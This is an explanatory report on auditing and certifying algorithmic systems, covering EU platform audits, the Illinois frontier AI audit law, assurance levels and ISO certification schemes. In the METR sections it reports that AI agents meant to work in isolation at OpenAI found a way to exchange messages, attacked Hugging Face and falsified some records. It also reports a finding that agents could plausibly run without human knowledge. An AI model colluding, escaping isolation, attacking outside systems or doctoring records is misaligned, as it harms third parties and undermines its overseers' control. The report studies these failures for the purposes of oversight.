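It is harder to test whether auditors are too strict. By January 2026, nearly every service had received at least one negative conclusion from its auditor, while the Commission's 58 requests for information had led to 15 investigations and one fine. But many of the negative conclusions concerned late notifications or incomplete reports, while the Commission has concentrated on systemic risk. The lack of a fine for a service therefore doesn't show that its auditor was wrong.

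### Who decides what the duties mean?

The DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way and to assess risks "diligently". Before the first audit reports appeared, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warned that the law would largely leave the big accounting firms and their clients to decide what these words mean in practice.

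A company gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to check its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. If the company meets its benchmarks but the auditor has reservations about them, under the regulation the auditor gives a positive conclusion with comments. Terzis and colleagues call this process "benchmark-as-we-go" and expect companies and auditors to settle the standards between themselves over successive audits, with little room for researchers or the public. Companies might also choose auditors whose benchmarks are easy to meet.

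Terzis and colleagues also argue that the required level of assurance, known as reasonable assurance, favours the largest firms. The accounting profession developed it for work that could be standardised and repeated, whereas judging a platform's effect on elections takes creative research. The DSA lets auditors leave out parts they cannot audit if they explain why, and Terzis and colleagues feared that auditors would use this to avoid the hardest social questions. Google and Booking.com objected to the standard for other reasons. Google expected auditors to apply it inconsistently, and Booking.com said other sectors generally reserve it for highly quantitative subjects.

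The first round of audits confirmed much of this, but the accounting firms used less of their power than the critics had expected. In effect, EY let Meta decide what the law's vague terms required and checked whether Meta had done what it said it would. Under their agreement, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. EY copied its criteria from the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions where available. For example, Facebook defined a timely response to a complaint as one within 72 hours. It counted users as frequent offenders once they had broken the rules seven times in a year, and then blocked them for 24 hours. Holznagel found no instance in which EY explained why one of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

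Holznagel nevertheless defends the general design, arguing that vague duties become clearer as companies, auditors, regulators and outside groups each propose an interpretation, and that disagreement among auditors is useful. This works only if auditors offer their own interpretations, as FTI did to some extent when it used readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were clear. Publication also helps, because outsiders can now dispute Facebook's 72 hours, which they might not otherwise have known about. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, reports that regulators spent a year studying the first round for recurring risks.

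The criteria have become clearer in at least one area, the protection of minors. The Commission published guidelines on it in July 2025, and most companies in the 2026 round now compare their own procedures with them, according to Scott and Jahangir. This improvement came from the regulator rather than from negotiations between auditors and platforms. The Commission has given less precise guidance on systemic risk, and KPMG still found broad and subjective interpretations there after two rounds.

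Repeated audits also won't improve the criteria much if companies can replace strict auditors with more lenient ones. Terzis and colleagues suggest that regulators could check whether particular auditors consistently understate certain risks, and require auditors to list any documents a company refused to provide. Regulators could do both without a new law.

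## What do audits of frontier AI developers check?

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that train the most capable AI models, starting in 2028. The auditors will mostly compare a company's conduct with a safety plan that the company wrote itself, whereas auditors of online platforms in the EU have to interpret loosely worded legal duties. Until now, outsiders have generally needed an invitation to look inside these AI developers, and the developers have largely decided what the outsiders could see.

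### The Illinois act

The bill passed with support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that meets only the computing threshold must publish basic information about its model but doesn't need an audit.

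From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A biased hiring tool therefore falls outside the act, however many people it harms.

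The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. Every year, the company must hire an independent auditor to check that it complies with the section of the act that contains these duties. That section also requires a report on each new model and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them.

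The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend how the company can improve its compliance. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people in charge of the framework and given them enough authority. The report must disclose who did the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed.

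The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the models, so a company and its auditor could disagree about whether a model is one of these materials. The company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets much as the secure rooms that Casper and colleagues proposed would, but an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend a disputed finding.

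Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself, removing only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The company must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and five years afterwards, so the attorney general could presumably try to obtain it in a lawsuit.

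Only the attorney general can sue over violations of these duties, such as failing to have an audit or to follow the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest companies covered, $3 million is only 0.6% of a year's revenue.

### Keeping a weak promise

Suppose a company commits in its framework to ask each new model 200 questions about making biological weapons, and to withhold any model that answers more than 80% correctly. A new model scores 75%, and the company releases it. The company has complied if its staff asked all 200 questions, scored the answers honestly and had the authority to stop the release, all of which an auditor can check.

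A model that scores 75% might still help somebody make a weapon. The act sets no maximum score, and it doesn't ask the auditor to judge whether 80% was a sensible limit. The company could raise the limit to 95% the following year, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. An auditor can therefore find that a company kept its promises without judging whether those promises were good enough. Facebook's auditors similarly tested the company against its own definition of a timely reply, although in that case the law did require replies to be timely.

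The auditor can do a little more than this example suggests. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, so the auditor could object to one that ignored them. If the company publicly called the risk negligible when its own tests suggested otherwise, the auditor could report the statement as misleading. But the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and experts disagree enough about these risks that many optimistic statements would probably qualify.

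Knowing whether a company kept its promises is still useful. A company racing a competitor might cut its tests short, and the public would be unlikely to find out. Anyone can read the framework and argue that the 80% limit is too high, but checking whether the company observed it requires inside access.

### California, New York and the EU

Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose transparency and safety duties on large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on their models, and send state officials risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. Neither requires anything like the Illinois audit (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

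Under the California and New York laws, the company in the example would publish its framework and a summary of its assessment, and readers would have to trust that the staff had asked all 200 questions. If they hadn't, a whistleblower might reveal it. In Illinois, an auditor should check this every year. Since companies generally sell the same models nationwide, people in the other two states will benefit from the published audits too.

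The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits developers of the most capable models to having qualified, independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. The developer can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

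The Code's evaluators examine the model, while the Illinois auditor examines whether the company followed its procedures. In the example, an evaluator might discover that a model that scored 75% gives dangerous help when someone rephrases the questions. An Illinois auditor could miss this, but would be more likely than the evaluator to learn that managers had overruled staff who wanted to delay the release.

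### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller scheme that would cover both. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI. Some other contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and the product-testing company UL Solutions, so they have both a stake in the idea and relevant experience.

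Under one proposal, auditors would verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against regulations and the industry's best practices. A company could then fail despite following its own framework perfectly, if that framework was weaker than its competitors'. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI, a much wider scope than the Illinois focus on catastrophic risk.

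They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. An auditor might approve a public chatbot while the company's engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. A company might also put good filters on its chatbot but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could steal them and run the model without the filters. Records of the company's computer use could reveal a large training run that it hadn't mentioned to the auditor.

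The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might report that they repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

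| Level | Time | Typical access | What an auditor can detect | What an auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety policies | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
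| 2: moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the model's internals; safety documents, computing records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
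| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and thought level 4 was not yet feasible. Level 4 is based partly on how arms control treaties are verified, and they suggest that the US and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

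The Illinois act doesn't specify a level of assurance. But auditors mainly have to determine whether the company did what it promised in its framework, and at level 1 they can't detect gaps between documents and practice. An audit would probably have to reach level 2 to do this properly. If the cost estimates are right, that could cost more than the maximum penalty for a company's first failure to have an audit.

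### Outside assessments in 2025 and 2026

Some of the best-documented outside assessments come from METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. METR began by testing models, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were done in partnership with the developer, and the other three covered the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen. These evaluations measure what a model can do with little human help, but don't establish whether its developer follows a safety framework. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it does accept free model access and usage credits.

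METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments for the safety of its systems. In October 2025, it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a model to be reasonably complete and the redactions to be justified on balance (METR, 2025). It was more critical of a later report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

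That argument relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, among other problems. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures might not have asked whether the survey supported the argument.

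From February 2026, METR assessed whole companies in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem. They also supplied confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and a public one after the companies had approved what confidential information it could include. The main finding, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge, at least on a small scale.

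### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. The technology newsletter Platformer notes that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail. The Illinois act wouldn't have required an outside investigation either, since it only requires developers to report serious incidents to the state.

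METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of an investigation at OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including which models were involved, what the agents did and why, and whether the agents tried to hide it. OpenAI chose the period to investigate, which ended on 13 July, but agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date.

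The agreement excluded the questions that would matter most in an audit of the company. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended or whether the planned repairs would work. It also didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI published its own account of the incident, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company used advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR didn't see OpenAI's account before publication or check its claims.

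OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. The investigators noted that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the model that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

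To check whether the records were complete, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board for the week of the attack. They found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments by the agents. They saw no successful attempt to delete or rewrite records afterwards but couldn't rule one out. They also couldn't rule out that other models had played a small part.

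Three people couldn't read this much material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. This used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided for free, which is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire level 1 audit would cost. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and tended to describe the attackers' conduct too charitably. METR found no case in which the analysis agents had lied, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

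OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it. The investigators also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

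### Who could do the audits?

Illinois requires audits of frontier AI developers, but the profession that would carry them out hardly exists. The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which is American accountants' term for the rules on auditing financial statements. Frontier AI has no equivalent rules. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside assessments as only beginning to develop, and they call for a programme to accredit auditors and a separate body to oversee them. METR has relevant experience, but its investigation at OpenAI relied on three people and a great deal of unreliable AI assistance.

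The usual reply is that a legal mandate creates the profession, because firms have little reason to train specialists until the law guarantees steady work. Britain's accountancy bodies, for instance, formed soon after the act of 1844. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, argued that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do these audits. The Illinois act also doesn't require audits until about 18 months after its signing. Few companies are likely to meet both the computing and revenue thresholds, so a handful of competent teams might be enough at first.

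Demand for audits has not guaranteed competent auditors elsewhere, however. Under New York City's law, some auditors miscalculated simple ratios, and the EU's platform audits went largely to accounting firms, some of which gave no assurance on the algorithms. Illinois is stricter than New York City because its auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. But the developer chooses the auditor and nobody has to approve the choice, which is one reason legislators in California and Congress have proposed that governments license or certify auditors.

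## What does a certification scheme add to an audit?

A certification scheme sets out what the assessor must examine, who decides whether the evidence is good enough, how long the decision lasts and what can end it early. If an AI developer in Illinois abandons its safety framework a month after a favourable audit report, the report will still stand, because there is no certificate to withdraw.

### From evidence to certificate

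ISO (2025) sets out the steps of conformity assessment in the draft second edition of standard 17067, its guide to schemes. In selection, the assessor plans the work and chooses what to examine. For software that scores CVs, this means choosing a version, a list of requirements and a sample of applications. Determination means collecting evidence by testing, inspection, auditing or other methods. A reviewer then considers whether the evidence is suitable and sufficient, and someone decides whether it shows that the tool meets the requirements. If it does, the certifier issues a statement saying so, called the attestation. Some schemes add surveillance, which repeats some of these activities later to keep the statement valid.

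An audit mainly supplies the evidence. Auditors also select what to examine, since they can't examine everything, and they may finish with an opinion that resembles a decision. But ISO calls the decision the defining activity of conformity assessment and treats it as separate from the evidence. Test or inspection results apply only to the items examined, while a certificate can cover the whole object. If an assessor runs 10,000 applications through the hiring tool, the test report describes what happened to those 10,000. The certificate states that the tool meets the requirements, including for applications nobody has tested. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the sample supports that broader claim.

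Product certifiers must also have someone who didn't collect the evidence decide whether to certify. The *ISO/IEC 17065:2012 Working Document* (2024), a checklist that the American accreditation body PJLA uses to assess these certifiers, applies the same rule to the review of the evidence, though one person can both review it and make the decision. An assessor who has spent weeks with the vendor's engineers may be reluctant to fail them, or may overlook a gap in the assessment. A colleague who sees only the file can refuse certification more easily, though the vendor pays the certifier that employs them both.

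The rules for certifying management systems are similar. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by another American accreditation body, auditors must tie each failure to a specific requirement and must not suggest its cause or solution. The client must correct major failures before it can get the certificate, but only needs a plan to correct minor ones. This is more forgiving than the EU's platform audits, in which one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

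The standards are changing. ISO now lists the new edition of its guide as a final draft, and the German standards body, DIN (2026), invited comments on a revised standard for product certifiers until 28 October 2026.

### Types of scheme

ISO's draft describes seven types of scheme for products, services and processes. All include the steps up to attestation but differ in what the certifier does afterwards. ISO developed these types with manufactured goods in mind, so the last column of the table lists what each might mean for hiring software.

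| Type | Checks after the first decision | Possible equivalent for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | None; the certificate covers the type of product examined | Test one version once |
| 1b | None; the certificate covers one batch | Certify every installed copy of one version |
| 2 | Samples from the market | Test the live tool through an ordinary customer's account |
| 3 | Samples from the factory, and the production process | Test new versions before release, and inspect how the vendor retrains and releases them |
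| 4 | Samples from the factory, the market or both, and the production process | Test versions before or after release, and inspect the release process |
| 5 | As type 4, but the certifier can audit the management system as well as the production process, or instead of it | As type 4, with an audit of how the vendor manages bias |
| 6 | A service or process, and the management system behind it | Watch the vendor run the tool for an employer, and audit the vendor |

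Type 1a comes close to a one-off audit. The certifier examines a sample, issues a certificate and doesn't have to return. The certificate doesn't cover items made later, but the certifier may let the manufacturer use it as a basis for declaring that those items conform too. Such a declaration is reasonable for kettles from the same production line, and even more so for copies of a single software version, which should be identical. But a retrained version is more like a new design, and the certifier wouldn't have checked a vendor's claim that it is equivalent to the old one.

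A type 1a certificate differs from an audit with fixed criteria and a pass mark mainly by adding a separate decision and a formal statement. The word "scheme" doesn't clearly separate the two either, because under ISO's definition a scheme exists whenever someone carries out a conformity assessment, even if the parties have only agreed the rules orally.

Type 2 schemes test samples from the market. This shows what customers receive and offers some protection against a vendor that gives the certifier a better version than it sells, but it is expensive, and by the time the certifier finds a fault the product is already in use. Type 3 schemes test at the factory, which can catch a fault before release but misses anything that goes wrong on the way to the customer. With hiring software, a lot can go wrong after it leaves the vendor, because each employer chooses its own cut-off score and filters.

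### Audit and certification compared

The table compares a typical one-off audit with product certification. The certification column draws mainly on the requirements in PJLA's checklist and on ISO's draft.

| | One-off audit | Certification under a scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The auditor may explore freely or choose criteria for the job | The scheme fixes them in advance for all applicants |
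| Object and version | Whatever the auditor examined; some reports don't name a version | The certificate must identify the object unambiguously |
| Pass mark | Often none | The requirements must support a yes-or-no decision |
| Who decides | Usually the auditor who collected the evidence | Someone who took no part in collecting it |
| Validity | The report describes the system at the time of the audit | The certificate lasts until it expires or the certifier withdraws it |
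| Use of a mark | Usually none | The vendor may display one if the scheme allows it |
| Public register | Only if the client, the auditor or a law provides one | The certifier keeps a directory and confirms on request whether a certificate is valid |
| Complaints | Usually no procedure once the audit is over | The vendor must record them, and the certifier must investigate those about its certification |
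| Changes to the product | The vendor needn't tell the auditor | The vendor must promptly tell the certifier about changes that may affect conformity |
| Suspension and withdrawal | The auditor can correct a mistaken report but has nothing to suspend | The certifier can suspend, narrow or withdraw the certificate |

Some of these protections are weaker than they look. The criteria must exist in advance, but ISO accepts requirements as general as "safe to use". It recommends, but doesn't require, measurable results with limits and tolerances. The certifier must confirm whether a certificate is valid when asked, but it doesn't have to publish a list. Surveillance is compulsory only if the scheme requires it or the vendor keeps displaying a certification mark.

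The contract between certifier and vendor is a more definite advantage. It must forbid misleading statements about the certificate and require the vendor's claims to match what the certifier examined. Under such a contract, a certifier could have told the New York vendor to withdraw its claim that its audit had ruled out any bias, and could have suspended the vendor's certificate if it refused.

### A tool audited in January and retrained in March

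Suppose an auditor tests the hiring tool in January on applications from 5,000 men and 5,000 women. The tool recommends 1,500 of the men and 1,350 of the women, so the impact ratio is 27% divided by 30%, or 0.90. In March, the vendor retrains the tool on newer data, and nobody repeats the test. On the same applications, the tool would now recommend 1,500 men and 1,100 women, a ratio of 0.73.

The January report is still accurate about the January version. An employer in New York could rely on it until the following January, because the city's law limits the time since the last audit, not changes to the tool. An applicant who reads the report in June would see a ratio of 0.90 and have no way of knowing that it no longer applies.

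Suppose the vendor instead has a certificate that requires a ratio of at least 0.80. If the certificate covers only the January version, the vendor can't advertise the March version as certified until the certifier extends the certificate. If it covers the product through successive updates, the vendor must report the retraining without delay, and the certifier then decides whether to accept the change, repeat some tests or start a new evaluation.

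If a new test shows the ratio of 0.73, the certifier can suspend the certificate and tell the vendor what it must do to get it back. The certifier must also change its public information so that nothing suggests the product is still certified. If the vendor doesn't fix the problem, the certifier can withdraw the certificate. Suspension or withdrawal doesn't force the vendor to stop selling the tool unless a law or a customer's contract requires the certificate.

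All of this depends on the vendor reporting the change. A vendor that considers retraining routine maintenance might not report it, and one that knows about the lower ratio has a reason not to. In a type 2 scheme, the certifier might discover the problem by testing the live tool, but only at the next check.

### Yearly audits and one-off certificates

Repetition alone doesn't turn an audit into certification. New York's bias audits, the EU's platform audits and the Illinois audits recur every year, but each produces a new report on a new period, and none certifies anything. They also aren't surveillance as ISO uses the term, because surveillance keeps an existing statement valid and these laws create no statement to maintain.

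ISO's draft gives a similar example from climate policy, in which a company claims that its renewable energy projects have reduced its carbon emissions. An independent body checks the claim every year by reviewing documents, sampling data and visiting sites where necessary. The scheme does not include surveillance, because each verification covers a particular period. This suits claims about the past, such as last year's emissions or whether a developer followed its safety framework. It is less suitable for a hiring tool, because an applicant cares about the version that will screen their CV, which may differ from the version that was checked.

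Conversely, a single audit can produce something called a certificate, as in the criterion audit that Lam and colleagues propose. The same auditors collect the evidence and form the final opinion, and the procedure includes no surveillance or withdrawal, so it resembles a type 1a scheme without the separate decision. A buyer who sees such a certificate should ask when the auditor issued it and for which version, because nobody may have checked the tool since.

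### Thirty-six versions and three checks

Certification of management systems normally runs in three-year cycles. According to IAS, the certifier audits a new client in two stages, first to see whether it is ready and then to see whether the system works in practice. The certifier carries out surveillance audits in the first and second years after its decision to certify, and a recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits take place on the client's premises but needn't cover the whole system. The certifier can also visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate complaints or respond to changes.

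A certificate's expiry date is a poor guide to when the last check took place. Some certifiers have issued one-year certificates within the three-year cycle to make sure clients paid for the next audit and to reduce misuse. In March 2026, European Accreditation (2026), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, answered that this breaks the rules because the certificate must show the full cycle. Customers therefore have to ask the certifier whether a company has kept up with its surveillance audits.

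If a scheme for hiring software copied this cycle and the vendor updated its tool every month, the certificate would span about 36 versions. The certifier would directly examine three of them, one at the start and one at each of the two surveillance audits. It would examine a fourth at the recertification audit, but too late to do much for people who had applied under the current certificate.

If each of the 35 updates had an independent 2% chance of pushing the tool below the requirements, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. The certifier might never see the faulty version. If one update introduced a fault and another removed it three months later, a yearly check would have only about a one in four chance of falling within those three months. The tool might have scored thousands of people before the fault was removed.

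Checking every version in full would solve this, but it would be expensive, and vendors might then update less often, even when an update would fix a fault. Schemes have three main alternatives, which can be combined.

**Triggers for reassessment.** ISO recommends that a scheme state how far a product can change before it needs a new assessment. For the hiring tool, triggers might include new training data, a new use such as promotions, or a different underlying language model. EU law has a similar concept for high-risk AI systems, called "substantial modification". Suppose the vendor must report any update that changes the impact ratio by 0.02 or more. Twelve updates that each lower the ratio by 0.01 would take it from 0.90 to 0.78 without requiring a report. The scheme should compare each update with the version the certifier examined, not with the previous version. Even then, the trigger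 would miss changes that don't come from the vendor, such as a shift in the mix of applicants or a change that the language model's supplier makes without telling the vendor.

ISO's draft allows continuous surveillance through automated monitoring. The vendor's servers could send the certifier the selection rates for men and women every month, and a low ratio between them would set off an alarm. This would catch the March retraining within weeks. But if a monthly statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 36 months is about 84%. The certifier could use a stricter test or combine several months of data, but it would then take longer to notice a real fault. Monitoring also covers only what the vendor records, and a vendor that controls the records could leave things out.

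A manufacturer normally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device, including software that uses AI. Under a December 2022 law, it can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The FDA's guidance for AI software says the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any significant change outside the plan still needs one.

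A vendor of hiring software could do something similar, with a plan that allows monthly retraining on recent applications as long as the tool's purpose and the information it uses stay the same. Before each release, the vendor would run a fixed set of tests and keep the old version if the impact ratio fell below 0.85 or accuracy dropped by more than one percentage point. The certifier would approve the plan at the start. At each surveillance audit, it would read the test records for every version released since the previous audit and repeat a few of the tests.

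This deals with the 36 versions better than the other two methods because the vendor tests each version before anyone uses it. But the certifier now checks that the vendor followed a procedure instead of testing the product itself, much as the Illinois auditors will. An important difference is that the certifier has approved the limits in the plan, while an Illinois developer chooses its own. Reusing the same test applications every month would also make them less informative, since the vendor might end up with a tool that does well on those applications and worse on others. The certifier could prevent this by keeping some test data secret or replacing it regularly.

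### What a certificate tells outsiders

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) argues that certification is useful because it reduces information asymmetry, the gap between what a supplier knows about its product and what everyone else knows. This gap makes it harder for a buyer to pick a good supplier before the purchase and to check afterwards whether the supplier is keeping its promises.

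Two kinds of quality are hard for outsiders to judge. "Credence attributes" are visible only as patterns over many observations or at great cost. One rejected applicant can't tell whether a hiring tool is biased, but an organisation that collects thousands of results can. "Potemkin attributes" can be checked only by someone with inside access, however many observations outsiders make. They include how thoroughly the vendor tested the tool and whether the vendor followed its own ethical principles while developing it.

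An expert can learn much more from a full audit report than from a certificate, but most employers who buy hiring software can't judge whether an auditor used suitable data or did the calculations correctly. A certificate reduces the findings to one answer, based on the same criteria for every vendor, so buyers can compare products. If customers value the certificate, vendors also have a reason to improve, because they gain by earning it and lose something if the certifier withdraws it.

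Certification works only if the certificate is accurate. Cihon and colleagues call it "symbol-substance decoupling" when a certificate misdescribes what it certifies, for example when a vendor writes the required policies but ignores them. To prevent this, they recommend that assessors check continuously and collect their own evidence instead of relying on the vendor's documents. They also recommend that failure have serious consequences and that assessment not be too burdensome, since good vendors may otherwise stay away.

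They call the second kind of failure "means-ends decoupling". The vendor does meet the criteria, but doing so doesn't achieve the scheme's purpose. For example, a certifier could correctly verify that every vendor trains its engineers in ethics, but the training might not affect how the tools treat applicants.

The best evidence for Cihon and colleagues' argument comes from outside AI. Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that companies with these practices performed better. These findings are correlations. Cihon and colleagues note that companies with higher revenues tend to adopt such standards more seriously, so some certified companies might have done well without a certificate.

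Their survey of seven early AI programmes and proposals also shows that a scheme can exist without having any effect. Malta launched a voluntary certificate for AI systems in the summer of 2020. To earn it, most systems needed a software "harness" to handle specified failures and a "forensic node" to keep a log of their activity on Maltese territory. Nobody had applied when Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2021, and a voluntary certificate depends on buyers asking for it.

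### Immature criteria

Critics of AI certification can object that it fixes criteria before anyone knows what they should be. Freiberger and Buchmann, for example, found no established framework for certifying fairness in language software. Nine of their 14 interviewees said what counts as fair depends on how a company uses the system, and two said it changes over time. A scheme that chose one definition today might require vendors to keep meeting it after most experts had abandoned it.

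Cihon and colleagues give the example of a certificate that requires a particular dataset because it represents demographic groups well. When a better dataset appears, certified systems that still use the old one may perform worse than uncertified ones. They suggest that an expert body should review the criteria regularly, that schemes should pay for research into better ones, and that a "sunset" clause should end any scheme whose criteria nobody updates. They also favour criteria about people and institutions, such as ethics training for developers, because these stay relevant when the technology changes.

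Each remedy has a drawback. When a scheme changes its requirements, certifiers have to inform their clients and check that they have adapted. ISO recommends managing this change, for example with a transition period, but certificates based on the old and new criteria will both be in use until that period ends. Criteria about institutions last longer but provide less evidence about the product. A vendor with well-trained staff and clear responsibilities, as management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 encourage, can still sell a tool with an impact ratio of 0.73.

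The objection is strongest where experts disagree about the goal, as with fairness, or don't yet know how to measure it, as with some dangerous abilities of frontier models. It is much weaker for simple requirements. A certifier could already check whether a vendor identifies each version, keeps complete logs, calculates impact ratios correctly and reports the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Many of New York's published audits failed on points like these, and a certificate covering only these points would be useful.

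Criteria can be fixed even without certification. Facebook's auditor, for example, adopted the company's own 72-hour limit for a timely response. A certification scheme would at least apply the same limit to every company and let outsiders argue about it in advance.

### Faults outside the criteria

A certifier looks for the faults that its criteria name, and the rules in PJLA's checklist confine its requirements, evaluation, decision and surveillance to matters within the scope of the certification. These rules protect vendors from new demands halfway through the process. But a certifier might notice that the hiring tool marks down people who have taken time off to care for a relative. If the scheme covers only sex and race, and the certifier can't connect the fault to either, it would have no grounds for refusing the certificate.

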